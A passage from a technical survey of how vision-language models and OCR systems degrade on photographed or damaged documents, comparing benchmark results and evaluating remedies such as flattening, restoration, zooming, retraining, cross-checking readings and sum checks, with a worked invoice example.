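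| Systems | Tables | Running text | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 general VLMs | 10.7 | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| 12 pipeline specialists | 16.1 | 15.7 | 12.6 |

In both groups, scores fall slightly more on tables than on running text or formulas. General VLMs also start with higher scores on tables. As a share of their clean scores, they lose 14 percent on tables, 13 percent on running text and 12 percent on formulas. Each score measures errors differently, so differences this small don't show that one kind of content is harder to read in a photo than another.

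PureDocBench has no score for charts. The best evidence on them comes from Cheng and colleagues' OCR-Robust benchmark. On average, models lost about as much performance on charts, diagrams and tables as on other documents, but they lost much more under the most harmful damage.

The type of document makes a larger difference. The following losses are from clean to real versions:

| System | 180 academic pages | 138 education pages |
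|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 9.6 | 19.9 |
| OvisOCR2 | 8.3 | 20.4 |
| TeleOCR | 9.6 | 18.6 |

All three models lost about twice as much on education pages, although OvisOCR2 and MinerU2.5-Pro had scored above 85 on the clean versions. The cause is unclear because the two sets differ in layout and content, and perhaps also in how much photographing degraded them. Still, an average over all ten domains is of limited use for predicting how a system will handle a particular kind of document.

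### Wrong answers in mathematics

Tests that score answers give a more direct estimate of the harm, and one of them found very little. Khaki, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *VisTIRA*, took 5,000 math problems that existed as text, had a language model convert them to LaTeX, and rendered them as clean images. They then damaged each image with a random combination of blur, noise, changes in brightness and contrast, JPEG compression, a paper tint and slight rotation. These are the percentages of correct answers:

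| Model | Text | Clean image | Damaged image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.94 | 73.94 | 72.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.19 | 58.77 | 59.26 |

GPT-5 lost 6.0 points when the text was replaced with a clean image, and only another 1.3 when the image was damaged. The second drop is a net loss of about 65 correct answers out of 5,000. By McNemar's test, it would be statistically significant if fewer than about 1,080 answers had changed between right and wrong. In Liu's repeated runs on identical images, 11 percent of the answers changed. The same rate here would mean 550 changes and a z of about 2.7, so the 1.3-point drop is probably real. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gain of about 25 answers could easily be due to chance.

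Khaki and colleagues attribute Qwen's stability to a "visual-parsing ceiling". They argue that trouble with layout and formulas already limits the model's accuracy, so noise adds no further errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen answered almost 59 percent of the problems correctly from clean images. It presumably read most of those images well enough, and heavier damage could have made those answers wrong.

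Another part of their study suggests why the answers survived the damage. In a sample of 300 problems, those that Qwen solved from the image alone averaged 61 tokens of text, while those it solved only when it also received an OCR transcript averaged 87. The problems Qwen can solve from an image therefore tend to be shorter, with fewer characters that damage could affect. The damage may also have been too mild to change the answers.

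*MATHREAL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,000 school math questions selected from 1.5 million photos that users had uploaded to an online service. The photos have blur, glare, shadows, rotation, curved pages, handwritten answers and print showing through from the other side of the paper. The best of 40 multimodal models, Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro, scored 53.9 percent on a subset of 480 questions, under the looser of two scoring rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.1 percent and GPT-4o scored 23.0 percent. All of these models are now old.

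Feng and colleagues also gave text-only models each question's text and a human-written description of its figure. The best of these models, DeepSeek-R1, scored 53.8 percent, almost the same as the 53.9 percent scored by the best model working from photos. Much of the difficulty must therefore lie in the mathematics, the written descriptions or the scoring, so the 53.9 percent score is not good evidence of how badly photos harm a model.

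The benchmark also has clean images for 1,255 of the questions, and Feng and colleagues report notably higher accuracy on clean input. The gap may be larger across all uploads, because they kept a photo only if three VLMs, including GPT-4o, agreed that it showed a single, complete question. Photos that those models could not read at all would rarely have passed.

### Why the losses differ so much

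The losses in these tests range from about one point to more than thirty, and part of the spread comes from the tests rather than the models. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DocPTBench*, tested several specialists that later appeared in PureDocBench, including MinerU2.5 and dots.ocr. Both benchmarks score running text by edit distance, in the following table as a percentage, where lower is better. The DocPTBench figures are for English pages:

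| Model | DocPTBench, clean → photographed | PureDocBench, clean → real |
|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5 | 5.0 → 37.0 | 18.4 → 37.0 |
| dots.ocr | 3.2 → 29.8 | 24.8 → 40.3 |

MinerU2.5 made as many errors on DocPTBench's photographed pages as on PureDocBench's. But it lost 32.0 points on DocPTBench and only 18.6 on PureDocBench, because it already made many more errors on PureDocBench's clean pages. The larger loss therefore doesn't show that DocPTBench's photos were far worse.

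DocPTBench reports an average drop of 18 percent for general VLMs and 25 percent for specialists. These figures appear to be points of edit distance rather than relative changes. The edit distance of one specialist, PaddleOCR-VL, rose 27 points on English pages, from 10.5 to 37.5, which means it more than tripled. Chinese pages can be even harder. MinerU2.5's edit distance for Chinese text rose from 7.4 to 53.6.

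The severity of simulated damage also matters, and it can do several times as much harm in one test as in another. MinerU2.5 lost 32 points on DocPTBench's photographed set, and much of that loss almost certainly comes from simulation, because 981 of the set's 1,381 images are simulated photos. The other 400 are real photos of 100 pages under four conditions. On PureDocBench's digital versions, which also use simulated damage, MinerU2.5 lost only 6.1 points on running text.

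The task also affects the result, because a parsing test counts every wrong character, not only those that would change an answer. This is one reason GPT-5 could lose only 1.3 points on damaged math problems and GPT-5.4 only 2.1 on TableVista's simulated photos, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 12.6 on PureDocBench's real captures. The images and models also differ, so the three figures do not show how many misread characters it takes to make an answer wrong.

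Finally, the loss depends on how well the model reasons once it has read the page. In Liu's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost about three times as many correct answers on simulated photos when it wrote a program to do the counting as when it didn't, because fewer of its answers then failed for other reasons. More reasoning effort can therefore raise a model's accuracy on photos while also increasing its loss compared with clean images.

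### Do the strongest models lose the most?

Some results suggest that the models with the best scores on clean images also lose the most when images are degraded. In *VisTIRA*, GPT-5 lost accuracy and the much weaker Qwen2.5-VL-7B did not. On the font recognition test in *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Gemini-3-Flash had the highest clean score but lost 17 points under blur, while Qwen3-VL-8B's score changed little.

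Neither is strong evidence about reading documents. The first compares two models under mild damage. The second tests whether models can identify the font, size and color of text rather than read it, and blur can hide a serif while leaving the word legible. The order is reversed in PureDocBench, where models transcribe the page, with Qwen3-VL-8B losing 9.7 points on real captures and Gemini 3.6 Flash, a later model in the Gemini Flash line, losing 4.2.

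Among the 26 general VLMs in PureDocBench, those with higher clean scores tend to lose less on real captures (the correlation between clean score and loss is −0.46). The five with the highest clean scores lost an average of 6.6 points and kept 92 percent of their clean score, while the five with the lowest lost 12.2 points and kept 78 percent. Chance errors in the clean scores can't explain this, because a model with a clean score raised by luck would also seem to lose more, which would make the correlation more positive.

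The 26 models are not independent, since 15 of them belong to the Qwen family. But that makes it possible to compare models of different sizes from the same generation. These are the results for Qwen3.5, with sizes in billions of parameters:

| Size | Clean | Real | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60.8 | 47.9 | 12.8 |
| 2 | 66.2 | 55.9 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 73.5 | 63.5 | 10.0 |
| 9 | 73.9 | 65.5 | 8.4 |
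| 27 | 72.1 | 65.9 | 6.2 |
| 35 | 68.4 | 60.6 | 7.8 |
| 122 | 76.1 | 69.9 | 6.3 |
| 397 | 69.1 | 62.7 | 6.4 |

The loss halves between the smallest model and the 27-billion-parameter one, then stays roughly level in larger models. It correlates more closely with model size than with the score on clean pages. The largest model scores lower on clean pages than the 4-billion-parameter one, mainly because of a low table score, but loses considerably less on real photos.

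Among the 32 specialists, by contrast, the correlation between clean score and loss is +0.31, mostly because of OpenOCR, which had by far the lowest clean score and, with no table score to lose, the smallest loss. Without OpenOCR, the correlation is only +0.11, which is weak support for the idea that stronger systems are more fragile. Across all 58 systems, it is −0.06, or practically zero.

The claim also has clear exceptions in both directions. TeleOCR fits it, with the highest clean score of all models and the third-largest loss on real captures. GPT-5.6 Sol has the sixth-highest clean score among general VLMs but loses more than most of them. MiniCPM-V-4.6 scores lower on clean pages and loses even more, 16.5 points.

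A newer version of a model can also lose more than the version before it. Among three generations of Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-27B lost 6.2 points on real captures, Qwen3.6-27B lost 11.0, and Qwen3.8-27B lost 6.9. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B were less than two points apart on clean pages, so a team that tested this upgrade only on clean documents would have missed most of the decline.

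## What reduces the errors

Once blur has merged the strokes of a digit, the lost detail can be recovered only from a new photo, the original file or elsewhere on the page. Every other remedy makes better use of the detail that remains or replaces the lost detail with a guess.

### Retaking and flattening the photo

A second photo can recover everything the first one lost, unless the paper itself is torn or stained. Moving closer also helps, because halving the distance makes each character twice as tall in pixels. But someone has to notice the problem while the page is still at hand, and the models tested in *Q-Doc* judged photo quality poorly.

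Retaking a photo has a fair chance of changing a model's wrong answer, though it can also change a right one. WildDoc, a benchmark of questions about photographed documents, pairs each question with photos taken under four different conditions. *DocIntent* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 57.5 percent on average but only 30.5 percent for consistency across the four conditions. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, the figures were 83.0 and 75.5 percent. The models evidently answered many questions correctly from one photo and wrongly from another.

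Software can undo some of the distortion by estimating how the page was bent or tilted and moving the pixels back. Du and colleagues ran all the photographed pages in DocPTBench through a commercial flattening service. These are the overall edit distances in percent, where lower is better:

| System and language | Clean | Photographed | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL, English | 10.5 | 37.5 | 15.9 |
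| PaddleOCR-VL, Chinese | 12.6 | 39.6 | 21.1 |
| dots.ocr, English | 12.5 | 33.7 | 16.3 |
| dots.ocr, Chinese | 16.0 | 37.3 | 24.1 |

Flattening the photographed pages recovered about 80 percent of the loss in English and 62 to 69 percent in Chinese. PaddleOCR-VL's table score fell from 88.0 to 54.3 on the photos and rose to 82.5 after flattening, which is consistent with much of the harm coming from numbers slipping out of their rows. Its running text still had more than twice as many errors as on clean pages. Most of the photographed set is simulated, and a simulated warp may be easier to reverse with software than a real crease.

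*TeleOCR* (2026) describes a VLM that learns to flatten pages itself by predicting points that mark how the page is deformed. But TeleOCR had one of the largest losses on PureDocBench's real captures, so built-in flattening does not guarantee robustness.

### Restoring the image

Restoration networks are designed to remove blur, noise or shadow. Developers usually judge them by how closely the whole result resembles a clean image. A digit 8 pixels tall and 5 wide takes up about 0.002 percent of a page 1,568 pixels long. A network can therefore turn a smeared 3 into a crisp 8, and pass that wrong digit to the VLM, with almost no effect on the network's score.

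In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested three small open models on damaged images before and after restoration. Some scores rose when the images got worse. On MathVista, a set of visual math questions, LLaVA-v1.6 scored 26.5 percent with clean images and 30.7 percent with simulated fog. In LLaVA-v1.5, attention generally became more concentrated as the damage increased, and the researchers suggest that damage may suppress irrelevant detail.

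This paradox did not extend to reading. On TextVQA, whose questions depend on text in photographs, every kind of damage lowered the score of every model. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the strongest of the three, never scored higher on damaged images than on clean ones in any of the benchmarks. These are the TextVQA scores, with the damaged score first and the restored score second:

| Damage | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | LLaVA-v1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
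|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 63.8 | 77.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 56.5 → 56.1 | 59.1 → 58.7 | 65.5 → 69.3 |
| Motion blur | 54.3 → 56.8 | 55.1 → 59.4 | 61.4 → 70.3 |
| Defocus blur | 54.1 → 53.8 | 51.5 → 51.6 | 54.2 → 53.9 |
| Snow | 53.2 → 53.9 | 55.4 → 56.4 | 64.6 → 65.4 |
| Fog | 57.1 → 56.7 | 62.7 → 61.2 | 73.7 → 73.6 |

Restoration helped all three models with motion blur, recovering about half of Qwen's loss, but it did not help with defocus blur. Xing and colleagues also report that restoration sometimes made scores much worse. Some of those scores look like the result of failed runs, because Qwen scored 0.00 on multiple-choice science questions with images after every kind of restoration, and random guessing would have scored higher.

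*RobustVisRAG* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that retrieve a page from a collection and then answer a question from it. Adding a restoration step raised the share of correct answers from 41.96 to 42.25 percent on pages with simulated damage but lowered it from 42.99 to 40.42 percent on real photos, a drop that testing only on simulated damage would have missed.

Simple filters can also increase errors. Farazi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?*, tested seven filters and filter combinations on 1,334 lines from historical manuscripts. Sharpening lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's character error rate from 70.4 to 67.2 percent. Noise removal, higher contrast, conversion to black and white, and all the combinations raised it. Arabic letters often differ only by small dots, which a filter can remove along with the noise. The ranking of filters may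 not hold for a printed invoice, though, because the error rates in this test were so high.

DocIntent restores a page only when the damage seems to prevent an answer. The VLM judges whether it can answer from the current image. If not, it identifies the most harmful damage and calls a tool to remove it, such as one for blur, shadow or moiré. It then compares the images from before and after the repair, and if the relevant text has become harder to read, it undoes the change and stops using that tool. This raised Gemini-3.1-Pro's average on WildDoc from 83.0 to 84.3 percent and its consistency from 75.5 to 80.0. Qwen3.5-9B's average rose from 68.5 to 71.6 percent and its consistency from 49.7 to 55.6.

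These gains are modest but extend to real photos. The method is weakest at its first step, because a model that confidently misreads 11.8 as 15.8 is unlikely to call a tool.

### Cropping and enlarging

A zoom tool lets the model view part of a page at a larger size. In the version *InSight-doc* (2026) describes, the model starts with a copy of the page at r times its original size. To zoom, it specifies the page, a description of the region and the coordinates of a box. The tool returns that region at c × r times its original size, where c is greater than 1. The model can repeat this until it answers or reaches a limit on tool calls.

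If a service shrinks a 4,000-pixel photo to 1,568 pixels, a digit 20 pixels tall arrives about 8 pixels tall. A crop of the original that is 1,568 pixels across doesn't need shrinking, so the digit stays 20 pixels tall. Enlarging the crop beyond its original size adds no detail that the camera didn't record.

Enlargement alone can still help. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 567 failures on general images that zooming had fixed in three VLMs. They compared several ways of zooming in, including enlarging the low-resolution pixels eightfold per side and supplying the original high-resolution pixels. As a control, they did the same to a random region of equal size. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognized a purple object only after the enlargement, though the purple was already visible in the small version. This fits the *OCRia-1 Technical Report*'s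 finding about tokens per character.

The crop also has to contain the right part of the page. Vohra and Xu tested splitting images into four or nine tiles, and a two-step zoom, where the model names the region to enlarge and then receives it with an overview of the whole image. The overview matters for tables because a model that sees only "11.8" can't tell whether the number is for women or men. But leaving out the row above would remove the 15.2 that may have influenced GPT-5.4's misreading. *Learning to Look Again* (2026) trains a system to decide when and where to crop, and reports better results on six benchmarks than without zooming.

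This research mainly concerns small details rather than damaged pages, and Tang and Shin's results for blurry text don't show how much enlargement alone helps. Cropping can't restore a stroke that is missing from the original photo.

### Transcribing the question and key cells

Some errors occur because the model recognizes text but does not use it. Asking it to copy the question and the relevant cells before answering addresses this. Shi found that free-form reasoning recovers little of the lost performance, while reciting the evidence closes the gap. A prompt should therefore ask for the exact wording and numbers, with their row and column labels, rather than only for step-by-step thinking.

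Transcribing the text might have helped if GPT-5.4 had read the word "largest" but not used it. It would not have corrected the misreading of 11.8, because the model wrote that number down as 15.8. Transcribing can also reduce accuracy, as it did for GPT-5.2 on grade-school math in *Reading, Not Thinking*.

*When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* describes a controlled test of transcription on damaged pages. The researchers turned 217 clean documents into gray images at 72 dots per inch, added a watermark and a page header, and saved them as JPEGs at quality 55. Qwen2.5-VL-7B transcribed the pages, and a 72-billion-parameter language model answered questions from the transcripts. As mentioned earlier, the score fell from 0.825 with the text of the undamaged files to 0.756 with the transcripts, a net loss of about 15 answers.

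When Tesseract transcribed the same images, only 24.4 percent of the answers were correct. The combined score was zero because each task also required the label of the text block containing the evidence, and Tesseract garbled the labels, turning "b06:" into "0%:", for example. The VLM got every label right, apparently helped by the labels' regular pattern.

The labels on the real test scans had no such pattern, which may be one reason the same pipeline did much worse on them. A VLM that can restore a predictable label may not be able to restore an invoice number. The controlled test did not include a VLM answering directly from the images, so it does not show that transcribing first is better.

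### Training on damaged images

In *Robust-R1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to reason explicitly about damage to an image. They made 10,000 training examples and 1,000 validation examples from questions about everyday photographs, to which they added 16 kinds of simulated damage. For each example, GPT-4o wrote a chain of reasoning that covers the type and strength of the damage, its effect, what the undamaged image would show, and the answer.

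The model first learned by imitating a quarter of the training examples. It then trained on the rest through reinforcement learning, with rewards for identifying the image damage accurately and for reasoning at a suitable length. Its overall score on R-Bench, a benchmark of images with realistic damage, rose from 0.4845 to 0.5017. When the model was trained without the reasoning chains, the score fell to 0.4471.

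Tang and colleagues also claim a markedly smaller drop under damage than the other models had. Their own figures do not support this when one compares the trained model with its starting point. These are the scores on clean images and under the strongest damage:

| Benchmark | Original model | Loss | Robust-R1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMB | 80.60 → 74.50 | 6.10 | 81.41 → 75.35 | 6.06 |
| MMStar | 54.73 → 48.66 | 6.07 | 56.86 → 49.53 | 7.33 |
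| RealWorldQA | 65.22 → 60.65 | 4.57 | 67.71 → 63.26 | 4.45 |

Robust-R1 scores higher on damaged images mostly because it scores higher on clean ones too. Its training left the image encoder unchanged, so the visual tokens contain no more detail than before. These scores do not come from document benchmarks. On a document, working out what the undamaged image would show could encourage the model to invent a missing digit. He and colleagues instead trained their model to leave illegible characters blank.

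RobustVisRAG changes the encoder instead, to separate the content of a page from its damage. During training, an extra token collects information from all areas of the image, but the vectors for those areas cannot draw on it. One training objective groups these tokens by type of damage. Another uses matched clean and damaged images. Its main part is

L = (1/T) × Σ [1 − cos(sᵢ, cᵢ) + |cos(sᵢ, d)|]

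where T is the number of image areas, sᵢ is the vector for area i of the damaged page, cᵢ is the vector for the same area of the clean page, and d is the damage vector. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The first part therefore pulls the damaged page's vectors toward the clean ones, and the second keeps them unrelated to the damage. The extra token is unnecessary after training, so the method does not slow the model down.

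Chen and colleagues tested it on 1,891 question-and-page pairs, using printed pages they had photographed with blur, low light, low resolution, shadow or paper damage. They report gains of 7.35 percentage points in retrieval, 6.35 in answering from the correct page, and 12.40 for the whole process, which rose from 42.99 to 55.39 percent correct.

The whole system also improved by 7.82 points on clean pages, so part of the gain is unrelated to damage. When the same pages had simulated damage, the system kept 82 percent of its clean accuracy, about the same as the original system's 83 percent. Retrieval did become more robust, keeping 91 percent of its clean score instead of 85 percent.

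The scoring also accepts numbers within 5 percent of the correct answer. It would count an invoice total of 1,492 as correct when the printed total is 1,432, so it can't show whether the training prevents that kind of misreading.

### Comparing independent readings

A second reading of the page can reveal errors in the model's answer. If a VLM reads "rent" and a conventional OCR program reads "rest", at least one is wrong. Agreement suggests that the reading is right but doesn't prove it, because both can make the same mistake.

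Suppose two readers each misread 10 percent of 1,000 digits. In one case their errors are independent, and all nine wrong digits are equally likely. In the other, 80 digits are so blurred that both readers see the same wrong digit, and only their remaining errors are independent:

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 880 |
| Readers disagree | 189 | 40 |
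| Both give the same wrong digit | 1 | 80 |

If two readers make independent errors, about one in 800 of the digits they agree on is wrong. That rises to one in 12 if they mostly make the same errors, even if each reader is as accurate as before.

Two readings of a document can contain the same error if they share damaged pixels or a bias toward likely wording. Two requests to one VLM share both, even if they use different crops of the same photo. A second VLM may be biased toward the same word, while a conventional OCR program uses the same pixels but relies less on likely wording. A new photo provides new pixels, but the same model still has the same bias. Comparing models works better when they invent text, because they can invent different text, as they did in *When Low CER is Not Enough*.

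In the study with simulated scans, majority voting did not improve results on real scans. The researchers combined three sets of answers by majority vote and had another model reread 38 damaged pages. Together these steps changed 14.3 percent of the submitted results, but the combined score fell from 13.58 to 13.41 percent. Two of the three sets relied on the same page transcripts, so they shared the transcription errors.

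Farazi and colleagues tried something different, giving a VLM both the image and Tesseract's output to correct. These are some of the character error rates in percent, using the best VLM for each kind of material:

| Arabic material | Tesseract | VLM alone | VLM correcting Tesseract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean print | 4.7 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Aged printed books | 33.1 | 19.2 | 15.5 |
| Manuscripts, Naskh script | 69.2 | 70.4 | 60.6 |
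| Manuscripts, Maghribi script | 72.2 | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| Modern handwriting | 67.3 | 40.9 | 42.1 |

The researchers conclude that correcting OCR text with a VLM helps when enough of the text is right to guide the model, and can hurt when the text is systematically misleading. On the Naskh manuscripts, correction made 44.2 percent of the lines worse and only 36.4 percent better, but the total error rate still fell because of gains on longer lines.

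When the VLM was given Tesseract's output for a different line, the error rate rose to 81.6 percent, so the VLM did not reliably reject text that contradicted the image. A transcript corrected by the VLM is therefore not independent of the OCR output it was given. A system that treats disagreement between the two readers as a warning should collect both readings before either reader receives the other's output.

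### Checking sums and asking a person

A sum check compares a number with other numbers on the page, so it can catch a misreading that every reader shares. It misses errors that cancel out and doesn't check dates or account numbers. A program should do the arithmetic, rather than the model. In the study with simulated scans, asking the model to verify its answers by deriving the numbers again lowered the score by 0.013 on clean documents, because the model rejected correct fractions.

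A person can then check the doubtful fields. In the example with mostly shared errors, someone who checked only the disagreements would look at 40 digits and miss 80 errors, so fields where errors matter most, such as payment amounts, need checking even when the readers agree. The reviewer should read the image before seeing the model's answer, so that this reading is also independent. None of these studies measured how many errors such a review would catch.

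### A worked check of one invoice field

The earlier invoice lists 486.00 for toner, 436.00 for paper and 510.00 for delivery, with a total of 1,432.00. A user asks which charge is the highest, excluding delivery. The user types the question, so damage to the image can't hide the word "excluding". The model transcribes the paper charge as 496.00 and is about to answer "paper".

A program finds that the charges add up to 60 more than the printed total. The three misreadings that could explain this lead to different answers:

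| Suspected misreading | Corrected value | Highest charge, excluding delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, 496.00 | 436.00 | Toner |
| Toner, 486.00 | 426.00 | Paper |
| Total, 1,432.00 | 1,492.00 | Paper |

All three make the numbers add up, but two give the wrong answer, so asking the model to adjust the numbers until they do would be unsafe.

The system cuts the three amounts and their labels from the original photo, enlarges them, and has the VLM and an OCR program read each one separately. Neither receives the first transcript or the expected total. If both now read the paper charge as 436.00 and the other two amounts as before, the charges add up to 1,432.00 and the answer is toner.

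If either still reads 496.00, the user takes a closer photo and repeats the check. If the sum still fails, a person reads the paper invoice. If that digit is illegible on paper too, the field stays blank until the supplier confirms the amount.
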